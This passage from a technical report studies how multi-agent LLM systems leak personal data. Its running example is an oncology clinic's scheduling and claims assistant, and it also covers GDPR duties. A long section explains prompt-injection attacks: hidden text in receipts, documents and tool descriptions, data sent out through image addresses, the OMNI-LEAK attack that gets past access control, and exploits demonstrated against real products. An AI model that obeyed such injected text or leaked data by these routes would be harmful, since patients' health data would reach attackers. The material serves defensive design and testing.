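| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

GPT-5's rate under explicit instructions is 35.1% in the abstract but 25.0% in the results. Either way, instructions helped only a little. Most leaks were hints. In one example, a chairman privately backs a project because of an expected personal donation, and the hint is a remark that the project's success would help the chairman's finances and career. GPT-5 was also the judge, and it might be lenient towards its own phrasing.

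Juneja and colleagues found that agents that leaked more also tended to satisfy more of the task's conditions. But few negotiations succeeded. Agents using GPT-4 agreed on a proposal most often, in 13.5% of tasks, and agents using Claude Opus 4.1 or Llama 4 Maverick never did. A low leak rate means little if the agent cannot negotiate, so a leak test also needs to score how well agents do the task.

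The clinic would face this problem if the insurer replaced its interface with an agent. Suppose the insurer's agent asks why the patient took a taxi instead of the bus. The best answer for the claim is that the patient was too ill after treatment, and a claims agent that has access to the diagnosis has a strong reason to give that answer. An agent without the diagnosis can only ask a person, which slows the claim but lets the patient decide whether to tell the insurer.

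### Leaks that no single message contains

The leaks described so far were secrets that an agent held and passed on. An inference leak is instead a sensitive fact that follows from several harmless pieces of information. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a conclusion as an inference leak if it is sensitive, no single tool result supports it, and some combination of at least two does.

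In their example, an assistant prepares an expense report from bank statements, a calendar, contacts and search history. The bank statement has a restaurant charge, the calendar has a matching lunch, the contacts identify the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant combines these and sends the user's manager a report suggesting that the user is looking for another job.

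Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 such cases. In each, a single agent chooses among six tools, reads the results and answers a harmless request. The six models tested, which include GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest leak rate, at 86.4%. The average leak rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results to 93.4% when it depended on five.

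Four of the models could also reason in writing before answering. Their answers leaked in 81.4% of cases with reasoning on and 89.4% with it off, but the written reasoning leaked in 82.4%. In 11% of cases the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning, which an application may well store in its logs. Combining reasoning with instructions to disclose only what the task required lowered the leak rate in answers to 69.8%.

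These figures show that current models tend to combine clues and report the sensitive conclusion when the clues are there. They don't measure how often inference leaks happen in real use, because Qiao and colleagues built each case backwards from the sensitive conclusion, so that every tool result the agent needed also carried a clue. In a multi-agent application, these leaks are most likely to happen at the coordinator, because it collects the results from all the workers.

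Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for inference leaks in scenarios not designed to contain them. They tested whether a judge could work out the tracked secret from one channel that did not disclose it, from two such channels combined, or from what two agents knew together. The judge reported 550 successes in 179,098 checks, and the researchers rejected all 550 on review, often because the judge had guessed a wrong value. This is a useful counterweight to TOP-Bench, but many of the secrets were values such as names and numbers, and a phone number cannot be deduced from context. The risk is greater for facts about a person's life, because the person's actions give evidence of them.

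### Why a limit on each agent is not enough

Patil and colleagues (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied the same problem across several agents. As Qiao and colleagues describe the set-up, one agent questions others that each hold part of a table, then joins their answers, each harmless alone, to recover a sensitive attribute. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, asking the answering agents to reason step by step before replying blocked only 31% to 39% of these reconstructions. The questioning agent is an adversary, but an honest coordinator that collects the same answers could infer the same attribute.

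Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, try to put a number on the effect for agents that work in a chain. They use mutual information, written I(*X*; *Y*), which measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. It is zero if *X* reveals nothing about *Y*. Agent *i* holds a secret *S*ᵢ and writes an output *O*ᵢ, and a privacy rule limits what that output reveals about the agent's own secret: I(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ. If the secrets are independent of one another, their theorem limits what the final output of *n* agents reveals about all the secrets together:

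I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₙ

If every agent has the same limit ε, the right-hand side is 7ε for three agents and 31ε for five. The first agent's limit has the largest weight. This is an upper bound, so actual leakage does not necessarily double with each agent.

In experiments with small models of two to seven billion parameters, average leakage grew with the length of the chain, but much more slowly than the ceiling. For the largest model, on medical questions, average leakage was 0.49 with two agents, 0.70 with three, 0.90 with four and 1.05 with five.

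The theorem also leaves out the case in which a later agent holds other information needed to interpret an earlier message. Suppose the clinic labels types of visit with arbitrary codes, and the coordinator writes "B2" in an instruction. The code reveals nothing to a reader without the list of codes, but if the claims agent has the list, it can write "chemotherapy" in the claim. Neither agent's output revealed anything about its own secret, so the formula gives a ceiling of zero, yet the insurer now knows the treatment. This cannot happen when the agents' other inputs are unrelated, and the limits then add up, to 3ε for three agents. The clinic's agents all work on the same patient, so their inputs are related.

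### An inference at the clinic

The insurer knows that the patient visits an oncology clinic. A single visit on 21 May could be a yearly check-up for someone who recovered long ago. Suppose the assistant then files claims for visits on 11 June and 2 July. The three visits are exactly three weeks apart, a common interval between rounds of chemotherapy. The insurer could therefore infer that the patient is having chemotherapy, even though nobody sent it a diagnosis or a treatment plan and every field in the three claims is in the claims agent's allowed set.

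The conclusion can become quite firm. If, for illustration, one in five of the clinic's patients is having chemotherapy, the odds before seeing any claims are 1 to 4. If three visits at three-week intervals are 30 times as likely for those patients as for the others, the odds become 30 to 4, a probability of about 88%.

An ordinary leak test would pass all three claims, because it checks each text separately for disallowed fields. To find inference leaks, the clinic has to start from the conclusions it wants to protect, such as "this patient is having chemotherapy now" or "the treatment has stopped". For each recipient, it gives a judge model the texts that recipient has received, first one at a time and then together, and asks whether any of the conclusions follows. If a conclusion follows only from the texts together, the clinic has found an inference leak.

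The same test would flag the calendar company, which sees every booking and its length. The clinic could prevent that inference by booking slots without a name. It can't do that with the insurer, which needs the patient's identity and the dates to refund the fares. For those claims, the clinic has to decide whether to tell patients what a series of claims reveals before they file the first one.

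## Finding what hostile content or a compromised tool could extract

The leaks in the previous section happened while agents did ordinary work. An attacker will write text that ordinary leak tests don't include, so the clinic also has to work out what an outsider could make its agents do.

Attackers usually extract data through prompt injection. They put instructions into content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. A model receives the builder's instructions, the user's request and the text of any document as one sequence. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably tell which instructions carry authority. This is a privacy risk because the agent already has permission to read personal data, so the attacker doesn't need a password.

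### Documents, tool servers and memory

An attacker can type instructions straight into the application. Indirect injection, where the instructions sit in a document, email or web page that an agent reads later, is more dangerous for patients because the attacker needs no account. The AEPD warns that such text may be invisible to people, for example white on a white background, and can take effect as soon as an agent processes the file. It can also take effect several steps later, when the agent no longer knows where the text came from. Even an agent that cannot send email can leak data. If it loads a picture from the attacker's server, it can put the stolen data in the picture's address, and the attacker can then read it in the server's log.

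A dishonest or compromised tool server can keep whatever the agents send it. It can also put hostile text in its results or in a tool's description. An agent's context usually includes the descriptions of all its tools, so hostile text in a description can reach the model even if the agent never calls the tool. The server may also behave well while the clinic reviews it and change afterwards.

Shared memory can leak data even without hidden instructions. The AEPD describes people who ask a series of innocent-looking questions about schedules, roles or past decisions and piece the answers together. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that handles several people's requests in one context cannot reliably tell whose information is whose. If the clinic's assistant kept one memory for everybody, a patient could try to find out who else comes on Thursdays.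 A separate store for each patient would keep other patients' data out of reach.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) compared these routes in a six-agent application that analysed financial documents, using 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each. Hostile tool output made an agent act outside its permitted scope in 43% of attempts, messages from other agents in 31%, and direct user input in 19%. These rates are close to a worst case for the three 2024 models tested, because the paper reports the highest result among them for each attack. An agent can also act out of scope without leaking data.

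### Why several agents make it worse

In a coordinator-worker arrangement, workers usually carry out the coordinator's instructions without checking them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker therefore doesn't need access to the channels between agents, because a compromised agent passes on the hostile text in its normal messages. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful request when it came from another agent.

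*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) shows how planted text can defeat access control. The application it tested had a coordinator, a database agent and an agent that sent email. The database agent could read a table of employees' social security numbers only if the person asking had permission, so an attacker who asked for the numbers directly got nothing. The researchers instead planted text in a public table. When an authorised employee asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the planted text and fetched the numbers. It then got the coordinator to have the email agent send them to the attacker.

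The access control had worked as designed, because the request came from an authorised employee. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out more generally that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised.

Four of the five models leaked at least once in this set-up. GPT-4.1-mini leaked about once in every four to nine requests, while o4-mini leaked once in 3,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked by email, but in a version without the email agent it sometimes copied the numbers into the public table.

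One weak agent was enough to expose the others. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the coordinator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the workers, between one in 16 and one in 6 requests leaked data. The database agent had paraphrased the hostile instruction, so the coordinator no longer recognised it as suspicious. The clinic therefore cannot protect itself by using its most robust model only for the coordinator.

Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) reports that attacks on the flow between agents succeed even when individual agents identify the malicious text as unsafe. This may be because an agent that quotes the text in a warning still passes it on.

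### The test of three conditions

Willison proposes a simple test for whether an attacker could steal data through an agent. It is exposed if it combines:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text an attacker could have written;
- the ability to send data out.

An attacker can steal private data only if the system has access to that data, reads untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and has a way to send the data to the attacker.

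Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule: until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing anything, such as a booking, as well as sending data out.

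The AEPD has adopted the rule as a minimum for agents that process personal data, and specifies a restriction for each pair:

| The agent has | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content and private data | No automatic action, inside or outside the organisation, without human supervision |
| Private data and automatic actions | Only information with guaranteed integrity and security |
| Untrusted content and automatic actions | No access to sensitive or personal data |

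The AEPD stresses that the rule covers only cybersecurity, so an agent that passes it can still breach data minimisation.

### Two exposures in released products

In 2025, researchers found that GitHub's official MCP server met all three conditions by itself. As Willison describes it, the server could read public issue reports that anyone can write, access private code repositories, and publish changes that revealed the contents of those repositories.

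Google's programming tool Antigravity has the same weakness, spread over two agents. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack using an online integration guide that contained instructions in one-pixel type. As Willison relates, the main agent read the guide and collected credentials and code from the user's workspace. It then used a browser subagent to visit a malicious site, which received the data. Google lists the problem as a known issue.

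Both cases were researchers' demonstrations, so they show that the products were vulnerable but not that criminals took anyone's data. Willison says vendors promptly fixed almost all the similar flaws in their own products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Nobody makes these fixes for a clinic that combines tools from several suppliers.

### The clinic, agent by agent

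Suppose the clinic now lets patients upload train receipts, and the coordinator reads each receipt to find the fare. An attacker could run a website that sells cheap tickets and hide instructions in its receipts. Suppose also that the calendar service can email an invitation to any address. If the clinic takes each agent separately, it gets this table:

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Can send data out | Conditions met |
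|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Yes: name, appointment time | Yes: receipts | No: it only messages the workers and replies to the patient in plain text | 2 |
| Scheduling agent | Yes: name, phone, appointment time | No: it reads only the coordinator's instructions and free slots | Yes: calendar invitations | 2 |
| Claims agent | Yes: name, ID number, bank account, appointment time | No: it reads only the coordinator's instructions and the insurer's replies | Yes: the insurer's interface | 2 |

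Every agent passes. The "no" for the coordinator depends on the chat window showing plain text, because data could leak through a reply that loads an image.

The application as a whole still has all three conditions, because the coordinator reads receipts, the claims agent holds the bank account number, and the scheduling agent sends invitations to people outside. A hostile receipt could lead the coordinator to ask the claims agent for the account number "for the record" and then tell the scheduling agent to add it to an outside guest's invitation. Each message would look like ordinary delegation.

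The mistake is in the "untrusted content" column. The workers read only the coordinator's messages, but the coordinator has read the receipt, and a message is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy thing its sender has read. Private data spreads in the same way. The clinic should add to each agent's row everything that can reach it through messages or shared storage, then repeat the test. Both workers will then meet all three conditions. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) gives an example with a shared file, in which one agent reads sensitive material and writes the file, and another reads it and tries to send data out. A later section covers information-flow control, which enforces this reasoning in code.

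Following the AEPD's wording might have exposed the problem earlier. It restricts automatic actions that have an effect inside the organisation, which arguably include telling another agent to release a bank account number. But most builders would count only tool calls as such actions.

Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest condition to remove, and that is true here. The clinic can have ordinary code send invitations only to the address on the patient's file. The claims agent can already reach only the insurer. But Meta's broader rule also counts a false claim as harm, so the patient's confirmation screen must serve as the human approval. Ordinary code should write that screen, because a hijacked coordinator could describe the claim misleadingly. Meta warns that people may still approve without reading.

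### How the arrangement affects what an attacker gets

The three-condition test shows whether a path exists, but not how much data an attacker would get through it. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured this with the MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack) framework. They gave one agent a synthetic document with personal details, made another the attacker, and gave the group a harmless shared task. In one task, the group explained the purpose of the identifier on an adoption certificate, while one agent held a certificate with a child's name and birth date.

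In each of up to ten rounds, every agent saw the latest messages from the agents it was linked to. The attacker asked for details as though the task required them, because in early trials models often refused openly hostile instructions. The researchers then counted how many of the 104 personal details the attacker's final message contained or allowed a judge model to infer. They repeated this for six arrangements, groups of four to six agents, different positions of attacker and target, and four models. These are the average percentages leaked with six agents:

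| Arrangement | Links | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (everyone linked) | 15 | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Star with a ring around it | 10 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Star (one hub) | 5 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Circle | 6 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Tree | 5 | 15.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Chain | 5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that dense arrangements of agents leak more and recommend sparse or hierarchical ones. This holds for Llama and DeepSeek. For the two GPT models, the differences between arrangements are mostly within the variation between repeated runs, and with GPT-4o-mini the tree arrangement leaked most.

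The distance between attacker and target explains the results better than the number of links. In the six-agent chain with Llama, an attacker next to a target at the end of the chain recovered 21.8% of the details. This fell to 13.5% at two steps, 6.4% at three, 3.5% at four and 1.3% at five. Attackers next to their targets elsewhere in the chain recovered 23% to 28%, about as much as in the complete arrangement. The star has as few links as the chain but leaked nearly as much as the complete arrangement, because no two agents are more than two steps apart.

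The clinic's application connects its agents in a star, with the coordinator at the hub. In MAMA's test of a star with Llama, an attacker at the hub recovered 26% of the information an outer agent held, compared with 13% for an attacker in another outer agent. The coordinator is therefore the worst agent to read receipts. A separate worker should read them and return only the fare, and ordinary code should check that the result is a number, because a number can't contain instructions.

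In MAMA's tests, times and places leaked most readily, names leaked rarely, and regulated identifiers almost never leaked. These results are less reassuring for an oncology clinic, where an appointment's time and place already count as health data. Most leaks came in the first three rounds, so limiting conversation length would help little.

These results seem to contradict Ogundoyin and Ikram's finding that a hierarchy spread secrets the most. But Ogundoyin and Ikram measured whether any added agent received the secret, whereas Liu and colleagues measured what one attacker in a known position could recover.

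### Testing with a hostile receipt

The clinic can test this with its invented patient. It uploads a receipt with a hidden instruction to send a planted value to an address the clinic controls, then checks whether the value arrives. It should repeat the test with hostile text in a calendar reply and in a tool description, since each reaches a different agent.

A failed test proves that the application is vulnerable, but a long series of passed tests is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because a real attacker will keep rewriting the hostile text. For this reason, Willison calls 99% protection a failing grade in application security. Naik and colleagues calculate that at one leak per 500 requests, a company of 100 people could lose data within five days, assuming each person makes one request a day and every request encounters the planted text.

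### The duty to keep data secure

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost and the possible harm to people. It also calls for regular testing of those measures. Prompt injection is now so well known that a clinic could hardly claim not to have foreseen it, and the AEPD's guidance lists it among the threats controllers should manage. If an application fails the three-condition test and has no human approval or other safeguard, its security would be hard to defend as appropriate for cancer patients' data.

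The clinic is also responsible for the tools it connects, because it chose them. Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The AEPD treats careless selection of models and software components as a threat in itself.

Two December 2023 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show how far a controller's responsibility goes. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), which followed the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its security was appropriate. In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (C-683/21), the Court held that authorities can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, but not for processing the processor carries out for its own purposes.

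If a calendar server secretly copied bookings to sell them, the clinic might avoid a fine for the theft. It could still be fined for connecting the server without checking it, and its best defence would be the evidence column of its data map.

### When the clinic has to report a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An invitation that tells a stranger about a patient's oncology appointment is a breach even if the clinic's own agent sent it, whereas oversharing between the clinic's own agents usually is not.

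Article 33 gives the clinic 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the AEPD, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notification must describe:

- what happened, with the approximate number of people and records;
- the likely consequences;
- the measures the clinic has taken or proposes;
- a contact for questions.

The EDPB treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the breach happens at the calendar company, that company must tell the clinic without undue delay, and the clinic's 72 hours start when it receives that notice.

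Article 34 also requires the clinic to tell the patients, in plain language, if the risk to them is high, as it would be if a stranger learned that they attend an oncology clinic. The clinic doesn't have to tell them if the recipient couldn't read the data, for instance because it was encrypted, or if the clinic has since removed the high risk. If contacting each patient would take disproportionate effort, the clinic can make a public announcement instead.

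The clinic can meet these deadlines only if it can reconstruct what its agents sent. The log it already keeps for accountability is enough if each entry includes a patient reference and the recipient's actual address, not just "calendar service". The clinic must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

Attackers can use agents too. In September 2026, Townsend (2026) reported in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that the AEPD had received its first notification of a breach in which an AI agent was the attacker. The agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Constantin (2026) reported in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that it also modified personal data and accessed invoices. At the clinic, an altered appointment time could make a patient miss treatment, and the change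 would be a breach even if no data left the building.

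## Removing or masking data before it is passed on

An agent cannot leak a value it never had, whether by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. The clinic can remove data at four points before the data reaches a recipient. The early points give stronger protection because the clinic's own code controls what happens there. The later ones depend on software that has to recognise personal data in running text, and such software misses a lot of it.

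| Option, strongest first | At the clinic | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fetch the field | No agent ever loads the diagnosis | The code that reads the patient record |
| Ask a yes-or-no question | "Is 10:00 on 21 May free?" instead of the day's bookings | A fixed set of harmless questions |
| Mask the value | "Ana Ruiz" becomes "Patient 4471" | A detector that finds the value in the text |
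| Filter the output | A check deletes an ID number from the confirmation | The same kind of detector, after the agents have already shared the value |

The Spanish regulator's guest-list example belongs in the second row because the agent asks the organiser about one employee and never sees the other guests. Even a one-word answer to "Is this patient having chemotherapy?" gives away the most sensitive fact in the record. An agent can also rebuild a list by asking many questions, since 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one item among a million. The clinic should therefore write the permitted questions itself and have ordinary code answer them, because an agent that answered them would have the whole list in its context.

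Filtering the output comes last because it happens after the model provider and the logging company have copies of the data. It's still useful as a final check on what outsiders see.

### Values that the model only carries

The allowed sets from the start of the example can shrink further. An insurance claim must contain the patient's bank account number, but no model needs to receive it. The claims agent can call a function with only the travel date and fare, and the clinic's code can add the name, national ID number and bank account number from the patient record before sending the claim to the insurer. The scheduling agent can book a slot in the same way, without receiving a phone number.

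That leaves the appointment time, which the models need to work out what "the following week" means. In the example request, the model provider received 24 copies of five fields under the allowed sets, and now receives eight copies of one. A hostile receipt also becomes much less dangerous, because the claims agent has no account number to give the coordinator.

The clinic has no such control over what patients type. A patient might write, "This is Ana Ruiz, I can't come on the 14th, the last infusion has left me too weak." The assistant has to read the message to do anything with it, so the only options are to mask parts of it or send it unchanged.

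### How masking works

Masking software finds sensitive values and replaces them. As in the leak test, pattern detectors look for known formats, such as the eight digits and check letter of a Spanish national ID number. Name detectors are small statistical models that recognise people and places, so they can find "Ana Ruiz" without a list of patients. Neither kind of detector will reliably recognise "the last infusion has left me too weak" as health data. Detecting such statements takes a language model like the leak test's judge. The clinic should run that model on its own servers, because a detector at an outside company would receive the text the clinic is trying to mask.

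There are several ways to replace a value once the software has found it:

- Redaction deletes it: the ID number becomes "[ID NUMBER]".
- A consistent substitute stands in for the same value every time: "Ana Ruiz" becomes "Patient 4471" in every message, so the agents can still tell that two messages concern one person.
- Format-preserving encryption turns a value into another of the same shape: the phone number 612 345 678 becomes 604 918 227, and only the holder of the key can turn it back.
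- Noise changes a number slightly: a patient aged 57 becomes 59.

Format-preserving encryption lets software that expects nine digits keep working, but an encrypted phone number may be someone else's real number. If it is, and the scheduling agent passes it to the calendar service before the clinic's code restores the original, a stranger gets a reminder about an oncology appointment. The data also needs to have enough possible values. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that a three-digit credit score was too short for the cipher they used.

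Metric differential privacy gives the noise a precise meaning. Let *M*(*x*) be the noisy version of a true value *x*, and let *d* be the distance between two values. For any two true values *x* and *x*′ and any output *y*, the method guarantees that

Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x*′)) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *y*]

A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With ε = 1 and ages in years, someone who sees "59" can hardly tell whether the patient is 57 or 58, because the probabilities of any given output differ by a factor of at most 2.7. For patients aged 57 and 77, the factor can reach e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the noise doesn't hide that the patient is middle-aged. Laplace noise, the usual way to meet the guarantee, would change the age by more than three years only 5% of the time.

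The choice of ε depends on the unit. With ε = 1, the noise would change a salary in euros by only a few euros, which would protect nobody. The code should draw the noise once and reuse the result. If it drew fresh noise for each of the eight model calls, the provider could average the values and get much closer to the true age. Noise is unsuitable for the appointment time, because it would send the patient on the wrong day.

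### Two systems that mask text for a model

Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) combine these methods in *Prϵϵmpt*, a system for protecting prompts sent to a commercial model. It uses format-preserving encryption for sensitive values whose format is all that matters to the model's answer, such as card numbers, and adds noise under metric differential privacy when the answer depends on the value itself, as with an age or a salary. They report that answers stay nearly as useful as with the original prompt. The system has a formal privacy guarantee, but this can only cover values that the system has recognised as sensitive.

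Masking can also remove information the task needs. If the clinic hides the type of visit, a model may book ten minutes for a treatment that takes three hours. The system in *GAMA* (2025) tries to compensate for such losses. It gives agents a private workspace, closed to others, that holds the original data, and a public one where they work together on an anonymised version of the task. One module then uses rules about the field to restore lost meaning, and another strengthens the reasoning by attempting disproofs. At the clinic, a rule might attach "needs a three-hour slot" to the masked visit. The rule must be written carefully, because a slot that long at an oncology clinic hints at chemotherapy.

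### Why the recipient has to matter

Preempt assumes one user and one model owner. That fits the link between the clinic and its model provider, but not the links between agents and tools, where what to mask depends on the recipient. The insurer needs the national ID number to process the claim, but the calendar company doesn't need it, so the clinic can't apply the same masking to both.

Ogundoyin and Ikram, whose measurements of how secrets spread through larger applications came up earlier, built a system called RECONS that takes the recipient into account. It sits between the agents and checks each message, tool call or memory entry in three steps:

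1. Detect. Pattern and name detectors look for sensitive values, followed by a more flexible model called GLiNER. A language model then reads the free text for facts that have no fixed form.
2. Decide. The system looks up whether this recipient may have this value. If so, the value passes unchanged.
3. Transform. Otherwise it encrypts formatted values, replaces names and addresses with consistent substitutes, and rewrites sensitive prose. If none of these works, it redacts.

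For example, the coordinator's message in the leak test names Ana Ruiz and mentions the last infusion. The scheduling agent would receive the name but not the remark about the infusion, and the logging company would receive neither.

Rewriting prose was the hardest of the transformations. In a development sample, the first attempt succeeded for 27 of 35 passages. The other eight failed three times each and were redacted instead. A vaguer phrase may still disclose the secret. When "pending harassment lawsuit" became "pending legal matter", the checking model still counted it as a disclosure. In the full test, the rewriting model sometimes copied the secret word for word and the checking model missed it. An exact search for the original value reduced the cases still flagged after masking from 67 to 7.

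### What RECONS achieved

The full test used 405 scenarios from *AgentLeak*, each run in six arrangements of agents. They contained 34,884 appearances of a protected value, and the recipient had a right to the value in 303 of them. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared RECONS with three alternatives: no masking, Presidio (an open-source tool that redacts fixed types of personal data), and redaction of everything the detector found.

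| Method | Unauthorised values still disclosed | Authorised values kept |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with one list of allowed fields for all recipients | 29.81% | 100% |

RECONS hid slightly less than blanket redaction but kept over four times as many of the values that recipients were entitled to. Blanket redaction kept 20.5% of these values, presumably only because the detector missed them. The 0.0% kept in the first row, where nothing was masked, looks wrong. By the paper's own definition it should be about 100%, since every authorised recipient should get its value without masking. This doesn't affect the comparison between the masking methods, but it is a reason for some caution about how the researchers computed that column.

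The column is also based on little data. All 303 authorised values came from 10 of the 405 scenarios, and Ogundoyin and Ikram warn against treating the gap as a precise estimate.

The figures for undisclosed secrets are more reliable but less encouraging. After RECONS, 10,116 unauthorised values still got through, and the detector had never flagged 9,657 (95.5%) of them. All other causes together account for only 1.3% of the values that needed masking, so improving the decision step or the encryption would hardly help. Any masking system with the same detector would have the same problem.

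RECONS missed 17.6% of names and addresses, 23.3% of formatted values such as account numbers, and 55.7% of what the researchers call contextual values. This last group includes diagnoses, the field that matters most for an oncology clinic.

Some of this is easy to fix. During development, the detector found only 19.6% of local phone numbers until the researchers added a pattern for them, after which it found 99.3%. The clinic should also add patterns for Spanish phone and ID numbers. Before tuning, the detector found only 39.2% of formatted values in tool calls, compared with 85.3% in messages between agents. The clinic may not need a detector for tool calls, because they have named fields, and ordinary code can block a call that fills in "bank_account" when the recipient is the calendar.

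### Who told RECONS what to allow

In a development sample of 2,109 detected values with a known recipient, the decision step correctly blocked 2,092 values and correctly passed the other 17. But the permissions it looked up came from the scenarios themselves, and the researchers used the same permissions to mark the results. The perfect score therefore shows that the software correctly applied the permissions it was given, but the test did not measure whether software could work out who should receive what.

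In deployment, someone has to write that table, and the 29.25% figure applies only if the table has no errors. If the clinic's table mistakenly allowed the claims agent to receive the diagnosis, RECONS would pass the diagnosis on every time and record the decision as correct.

The decision step also needs the recipient's identity. In the test, it had this only for messages between agents and reads from shared memory. For tool calls, logs, files and final outputs, it fell back on the same list of fields for every recipient. The clinic could identify the recipients of tool calls, because it has a closed list of tools and knows which company provides each one.

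In the last row of the table, one list of allowed fields for all recipients did almost as well as the full system. By calculation, taking the recipient into account stopped about 190 more unauthorised disclosures and wrongly blocked 18 authorised ones. However, in 395 of the 405 scenarios no recipient was entitled to the protected value, so checking the recipient could make little difference. At the clinic, five of the eight fields are permitted for at least one agent. A single list would let all three agents receive all five, giving 15 permissions instead of the nine in the clinic's table. The scheduling agent, for example, could receive the bank account number. Recipient checks should therefore help more at the clinic than they did in the test.

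Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried a stricter rule, which blocked a value if its recipient could pass it on to an agent that lacked permission to receive it. The rule would have blocked 14 of the 17 legitimate disclosures in the development sample, so they left it out. RECONS checks each hand-over as it happens, but not where the value could go next.

### What redaction costs

Redaction can make an application safe but useless. Ogundoyin and Ikram report in one passage that blanket redaction lowered task success in *AgentLeak* by 30 to 65 percentage points, and in another that the drop was 4.7 points. They do not explain the difference, so neither figure is reliable enough for planning. The larger figures fit better with El Yagoubi and colleagues' conclusion that current defences cannot both keep tasks working and protect the channels between agents.

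RECONS has no comparable figure because the test measured whether authorised values survived, not whether agents finished their tasks. All the methods were applied to identical runs, so the results don't show how an agent would react to a masked message. It might ask for the missing value again or invent one. The researchers had a model score how well masked text kept its meaning. Blanket redaction scored 99.3% and RECONS scored 83.5% (69.1% for contextual values). They put little weight on these scores, since a measure that rates deleting information above replacing it probably rewards tidy sentences rather than preserved meaning.

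How much masking interferes with a task depends mostly on whether the task needs the masked value. The clinic's assistant can still move an appointment if the diagnosis is redacted, but not if the date in the patient's message is. The clinic can measure the effect by running its test requests with and without masking and counting how many the assistant completes.

### Does the model provider still receive personal data?

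The leading case on whether the GDPR still applies to the clinic's provider if it receives only masked text is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It passed 1,104 of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could link to the commenter. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

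According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court made three points. Personal opinions relate to the people who hold them. Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because the recipient may be unable to identify anybody. The duty to tell people about recipients depends on what the controller knew when it collected the data, so the SRB should have mentioned Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the second point applies only if the recipient cannot undo the masking, even by checking the data against other information.

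The case never reached a final ruling because both parties withdrew it after the Court sent it back to the General Court, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. The judgment concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, not the GDPR, but EU courts read the two in the same way.

If a model provider only answers the clinic's prompts on its instructions, the masked prompts are personal data in the provider's hands too. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) state that data that is personal for a controller is also personal for the controller's processor. The EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. The rule is different for a recipient that acts independently. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to a research institute, which decides for itself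 what to do with them. The records are personal data for the institute only if it could identify the patients.

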